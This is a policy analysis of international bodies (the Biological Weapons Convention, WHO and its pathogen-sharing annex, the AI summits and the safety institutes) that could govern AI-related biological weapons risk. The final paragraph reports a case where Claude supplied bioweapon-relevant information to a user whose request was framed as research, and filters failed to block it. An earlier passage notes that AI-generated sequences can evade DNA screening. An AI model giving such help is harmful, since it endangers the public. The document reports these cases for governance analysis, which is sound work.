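Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, told the August session that he remained optimistic, but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many states would pay for another four years of talks if these fail. He heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better, and he suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Like the Convention, the Protocol is a treaty between states and has no place for AI companies. The delegates' impatience is a reason to worry about the Convention, but it does not amount to support for a body like NTI's.

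### Verification with AI

President Trump pledged an AI verification system at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, but the pledge had little visible effect on the negotiation over the next year. The daily reports from CBW Events on the August 2026 session mention no American proposal for such a system, though they record that the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. American officials may be developing the idea elsewhere.

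States parties are still some way from any verification system, with or without AI. The 2025 draft proposes a new working group to develop measures such as mandatory declarations, on-site checks and ways to investigate allegations. The group would report by consensus to the Review Conference due in 2032.

Researchers have started on the technical side. UNIDIR describes an early-stage project at two universities in Hamburg that uses AI to monitor industrial production. The model learns the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain and flags deviations, which could mean that somebody has substituted a strain that makes a harmful agent. The researchers aim to do this without exposing a company's confidential processes. The research group VERTIC and King's College London mapped the routes from acquiring an agent to building a weapon and asked which steps each monitoring measure would reveal.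 They found that the information states already exchange under the Convention left important gaps.

This work could eventually make the ban easier to enforce. However, it uses AI to look for weapons work in laboratories and factories, so a verification system based on it would not determine whether an AI model can help someone make a weapon.

### Support for both the Convention and the Forum

Many of the people who work on these risks see no need to choose between a new forum and existing bodies. *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* came out of an unofficial dialogue, mainly about military AI, among experts from the United States, China, Russia and ten other countries. INHR and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, co-host the dialogue. Its working group on AI and biology met experts at the Convention in Geneva during 2025.

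Recommendation 17 is for governments to strengthen the Convention by considering a mechanism that would give states parties scientific support on the risks from AI and other new technologies. Recommendation 18 is for them to take part in dialogues about further agreements, institutions or other measures against the gravest risks. Together they support the mechanism that diplomats are negotiating and leave room for new agreements or institutions. Neither is very demanding, since governments could satisfy both by considering and discussing these options. Only four of the 20 recommendations come under international cooperation. The rest are mostly about domestic measures, such as requiring safety evaluations and the screening of DNA orders.

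Fifteen organisations endorsed the list. CNAS did not, because it makes no institutional endorsements. The endorsers include Concordia AI, which launched the Forum's working group on evaluation with NTI, and Sentinel Bio, which paid for NTI's paper on managed access. A biosafety centre at Tianjin University also endorsed the list, and the Forum has a member from that university. These ties suggest that the Forum and the Convention are not rivals, though they do not prove that each organisation prefers a particular arrangement.

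NTI works on both the Forum and the Convention. It took the Forum's 2025 statement to Geneva, and Nicole Wheeler, who co-wrote the report that proposed the Forum, presented its findings to the scientists in Trieste. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), written by two of its staff, describes the negotiation as a chance to strengthen the treaty and argues that organisations like NTI can explain the science to diplomats and build practical tools. It adds that many delegations have few staff. In August, when the chair split the talks into parallel groups, some delegations had only one person available most of the time. A delegation that small is unlikely to include anyone who has tested an AI model, so it would gain the most from a good briefing.

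## The case for the World Health Organization and the AI summits

The Convention is the natural place for a ban on weapons, but the everyday work of keeping biology safe happens in laboratories and health ministries, which the World Health Organization (WHO) knows well. However, WHO has little influence over AI developers. The AI summits, a series of meetings between governments and AI companies that began in 2023, reach those developers but have paid less and less attention to biology.

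### What WHO's guidance says about AI

WHO has worked on biological weapons since the late 1960s. Its main current text is the *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022). Much of it concerns dual-use research, which is peaceful research that someone could use to cause harm. In the framework, WHO asks countries to manage laboratory accidents, the security of biological materials and data, and dual-use research in a single system. The framework includes checklists for governments, scientists, funders, publishers and companies, among others.

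The framework treats AI as one of several fields that are merging with biology. It warns that people could misuse drug-discovery software to find toxic molecules, and that existing rules may not cover risks that arise where two fields meet. That was a good assessment for September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. But none of the framework's seven worked scenarios focuses on AI, and WHO did not intend the document "to be prescriptive or to provide specific standards", so it does not give governments a standard for testing biological AI models.

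An expert group advises WHO on this work. According to WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*, it has 20 members, who serve two-year terms in a personal capacity. WHO includes AI in the relevant expertise, along with chemistry and nanotechnology. The members' posts are mostly in biosafety, public health, virology and law, and WHO lists nobody from an AI company. The group makes recommendations to WHO, which then makes recommendations to governments, so its advice does not go directly to the people who train AI models.

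Uganda piloted the framework between August 2023 and July 2024. The prime minister's office ran the project with WHO's support and Canadian funding, surveying research organisations and holding workshops for officials and scientists. In the foreword to WHO's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* (2024), Uganda's science minister names AI as one of the innovations driving the life sciences. But the pilot identified more basic needs: awareness of dual-use research, training, and clear policies to regulate such research. A country still putting these basics in place is unlikely to start by regulating AI models.

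WHO's newest guidance, *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), published on 5 February, explains how governments, laboratory leaders, publishers, companies and young people can use the 2022 framework, but it never mentions AI. Its answer on the private sector is about companies "operating in the life sciences domain", which leaves out most developers of general-purpose models. However, the guide is a supplement on using the framework, not a survey of new technology, and WHO has discussed AI elsewhere. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises a September 2025 meeting at which journal publishers and editors named AI as one reason risky manuscripts are hard to assess. They wanted better management of sensitive data and code, which would cover some biological AI models.

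### WHO's strengths and its missing member

The best argument for WHO is that an AI-designed pathogen still has to be made in a laboratory, where good oversight should catch a dangerous experiment whether a person or a model designed it. WHO can reach health ministries, laboratories and journals in countries that have no AI industry and that the Forum reaches only through a few individual members. It has also built up technical standing over decades, which a new body would take years to acquire.

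However, WHO's guidance is not binding, and WHO itself recognises that no single international body can be solely responsible for governing biological risks. WHO has no authority over security services or AI developers, and health ministries rarely deal with either.

The United States, long WHO's largest government donor, left in January 2026. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that without American leadership and funding WHO risks being poorly prepared to monitor outbreaks of modified pathogens or to compel governments to share data. He adds that states that allegedly run weapons programmes could gain influence over it. WHO could compel little from its members even when the United States belonged, so that part of the loss is easy to overstate. The damage is more specific for AI, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American,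 and a duty agreed by WHO's members would not bind the government best placed to enforce it on those companies.

### The pathogen-sharing annex as a test

In May 2025, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which is more binding than guidance but cannot take effect until they finish negotiating an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the proposed terms, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and companies that use them would share the resulting vaccines, medicines and money. The sequences matter for AI because developers can train biological models on them, and because anyone with a sequence can try to order the matching DNA. The annex is therefore a fair test of whether a health negotiation can deal with an AI risk that is clearly within its subject.

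On 10 February 2026, 24 organisations and scientists wrote to WHO's members to complain that the draft neglected this risk. Third World Network, a campaign group that signed the letter and reproduces it in *WHO* (2026), presented it as a warning from scientists, though 15 of the signatories are civil society groups. The argument is still reasonable. Once a genome is widely available, nobody needs a physical sample to recreate the pathogen, and AI can already produce sequences that get past the screening of DNA orders. Safeguards therefore have to start when somebody obtains the sequence, but many databases let people download sequences anonymously.

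The officials who steer the talks issued their next draft a month later. The IGWG Bureau's *Draft PABS Annex text* (2026) met the letter's five requests only in part:

| The letter's request | The draft of 9 March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Identify everyone who receives samples or sequences, and bind them by contract | Contracts for commercial users and terms and conditions for the rest, but databases need not verify who a user is |
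| Report research that makes a pathogen more dangerous | No specific duty |
| Make laboratories and databases accountable, with logs of access and use | Laboratories tell WHO when they pass on samples, and WHO may withdraw its recognition, but databases need not log their users |
| Report accidents, infections and digital breaches | No duty |
| Track and trace what is shared | A permanent identifier on each sample and sequence |

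The draft mentions neither AI nor synthetic biology. For biosecurity, it relies mostly on existing national and international law, which the letter had called insufficient. The identifiers would show where a sequence came from but not who had downloaded it.

One clause that could still matter for AI lets participants use the material "solely for the purpose of pandemic prevention, preparedness and response". On a strict reading, this would stop a company from training a broad biological model on the shared sequences. But the draft does not discuss training, and the rule would be very hard to enforce through a database that does not identify its users.

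In May the members gave themselves another year to negotiate. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two plans they considered in July. The African countries want each country or region to keep control of its samples and raw data, and want users to accept legal obligations early. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with different kinds of access. One of the main differences is whether users should have to register.

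According to Ramakrishnan and Shashikant (2026), in *WHO*, delegates increasingly agreed in July that users must be identifiable, but the EU, Norway, Japan and Switzerland still opposed registration as technically difficult. Most of the database operators proposed instead that AI track users by searching patents, regulatory documents and publications for the identifiers, but they later conceded that this would be hard. Ramakrishnan and Shashikant write for Third World Network and rely on unnamed delegates, so their account probably makes the case for registration look stronger than it did during the discussions.

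Supporters of registration mainly want to know who profits from their countries' pathogens. Registration would also improve biosecurity, since investigators would have a record of who had obtained a genome and casual misuse would become riskier. But registration would not stop someone who uses a false name, or a state with its own laboratories, and the genomes of many known pathogens are already public. A registration rule elsewhere would also achieve little if GenBank stayed open, because this US government database is one of the largest sequence databases and exchanges data with its European and Japanese counterparts.

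Registration also has drawbacks. Buder reports that industrialised countries worry that contracts applying from the earliest stages of research could slow it down and lead scientists to work around the system. These drawbacks would be easiest to justify for a short list of the most dangerous pathogens, which some members want for other reasons. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reports that in September members moved towards defining the annex's scope by a list of known pathogens and criteria for new ones. They still disagreed on whether countries would have a legal duty to share.

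The talks had produced no consensus by the start of November, when WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told negotiators, "You do not need to design a perfect system for all time." *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that France's global health ambassador, who had co-chaired the last stage of the Pandemic Agreement talks, was joining the leadership of the annex talks. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the current target for finishing the annex. A good annex could still make it harder to obtain dangerous sequences anonymously, although that would be a result of countries wanting their share of the vaccines.

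### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, focused on the risks of the most advanced models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said they were especially concerned about those risks in biotechnology and cybersecurity.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most specific language on biology. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 27 countries and the EU said that a model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They named the Convention and planned to work on thresholds for severe risks before the next summit. China did not sign this statement.

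The main statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 was about access to AI, sustainability and work. It set no such thresholds and did not mention biological weapons, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it. Biosecurity did come up at a side event that RAND and NTI organised. Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, in *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, report that participants wanted the AI and biosecurity communities to share information in ways that protect privacy, so that warnings would arrive early enough to act on.

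The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the largest of the four, with 300,000 people attending. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by researchers from the American think tank Brookings who took part, calls it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The United States joined 91 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU, in signing the Delhi Declaration, which is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. The declaration calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust", which is far less specific than Seoul's language on weapons. The Brookings paper reports no commitment on biology.

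A summit text can be specific and still have broad support. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which singled out biotechnology. A change of priorities explains the later texts better than a trade-off between support and specificity does. Many governments now worry more about being left out of AI than about what it might do, and the Trump administration has little patience for safety as a theme.

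### What the summits can deliver

The AI summits are among the few places where heads of government and the chief executives of AI companies meet to discuss the same risks, and they have sometimes led companies to make commitments. At Seoul, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before or during the Paris summit, so the summit deadline seems to have helped. Many of the biological thresholds that companies now apply to their own models come from these frameworks.

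The promises are voluntary, however, and the summits have no permanent staff to check whether anyone keeps them. Each host also picks its own theme, and by the time France had chosen a different one, no one was responsible for the severe-risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

American support may depend on agreements being non-binding. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings infers from the American signature that Washington may still accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation. Such cooperation would be enough for shared testing methods, but not for an enforceable duty to withhold a dangerous model from the public.

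NTI was unhappy with the agenda before the New Delhi summit began. Butchello, who co-wrote its managed access paper, said that AI and biology "still isn't getting the attention it needs". He wanted governments and research funders to reward developers who build safeguards into biological tools, and national rules to concentrate on the riskiest capabilities. NTI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the declarations support the complaint. Butchello also noted that safe and trusted AI was one of the summit's seven themes, so the summit could have addressed biology there.

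Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. The Convention's Review Conference is due that year, and WHO's members hope to finish their annex in May. Many of the diplomats who know about biological weapons already work in the city, so Switzerland could add biology to the programme with little effort. There is no sign yet that it has decided to do so.

### The institutes and the Safety Report

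Two products of the summits have lasted longer than the declarations. One is a network of government AI institutes, which grew out of the Seoul summit and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The American institute has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Brookings notes it remains active in the network.

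Unlike the summits, the network has permanent staff who test models. In its first joint exercises, in 2024 and 2025, several institutes ran the same tests and compared their results, which was useful preparation for agreeing on methods. The exercises covered how models behave in different languages and how AI agents handle risks such as fraud and cyberattacks, but not biology. The network and the NTI-Concordia group cannot currently do each other's work. Government institutes could in principle share sensitive biological tests that the Forum's evaluation group must exclude, but China is not a member of the network, whereas the NTI-Concordia group includes Chinese evaluators.

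The other product is the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley summit commissioned. Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the Forum's 2025 statement, leads a large international team of experts who review the evidence on general-purpose AI. The second full edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It concluded that nobody could say with confidence how much practical obstacles still hold novices back. It also cited a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

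The International AI Safety Report is already a fairly good joint assessment, while the Convention's science and technology mechanism is still a draft. The report acknowledges where the evidence is weak, and because it covers research from many countries, it does not depend on any one company's account of itself. However, it is slow to cover new models. The 2026 edition appeared two months before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which also made the Forum's spring scan out of date. Bengio's team published two shorter updates in late 2025, and more of those would help. The report also has no power to request unpublished data, and biology is only one of its many subjects.

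### The UN and the Trump-Xi meeting

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly began a parallel effort, creating a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the dialogue first met in July 2026. Both grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on technology policy, and they include countries that the network of institutes leaves out. But the Assembly confined both to non-military uses of AI, so a state's weapons programme is outside their remit, though misuse by a private group could fall within it. On biology, they could at most add another general assessment to Bengio's.

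Some of the risk may depend on two governments, the United States and China. Goldsmith argues that both have reason to cooperate on openly released models, which no single state can control. He wants states to adopt common standards for screening laboratory work and to share some intelligence, even with rivals.

On 24 September 2026, the day Presidents Trump and Xi met, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, by Nathan Paxton, made a different argument for talks, based on concern about what each side believes the other is doing. If Washington tries to lock China out of advanced AI, Beijing may suspect that the Americans also want an advantage in biological weapons, and may reconsider its own restraint. Laboratory guidance and a common test for AI models would do little to ease that suspicion.

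Paxton also pointed to new evidence that the danger is not purely theoretical. Earlier that month, Anthropic had documented for the first time incidents of misuse that could support the development of biological weapons. In one, its model Claude gave a user information because the research was explicitly about weakening a pathogen, and the company's filters did not block the response. Paxton hoped that the two presidents would begin to fill what he called a leadership vacuum. He was arguing for putting biology on their agenda and wrote before they had announced any result, so his article is not evidence that they agreed on anything about it.
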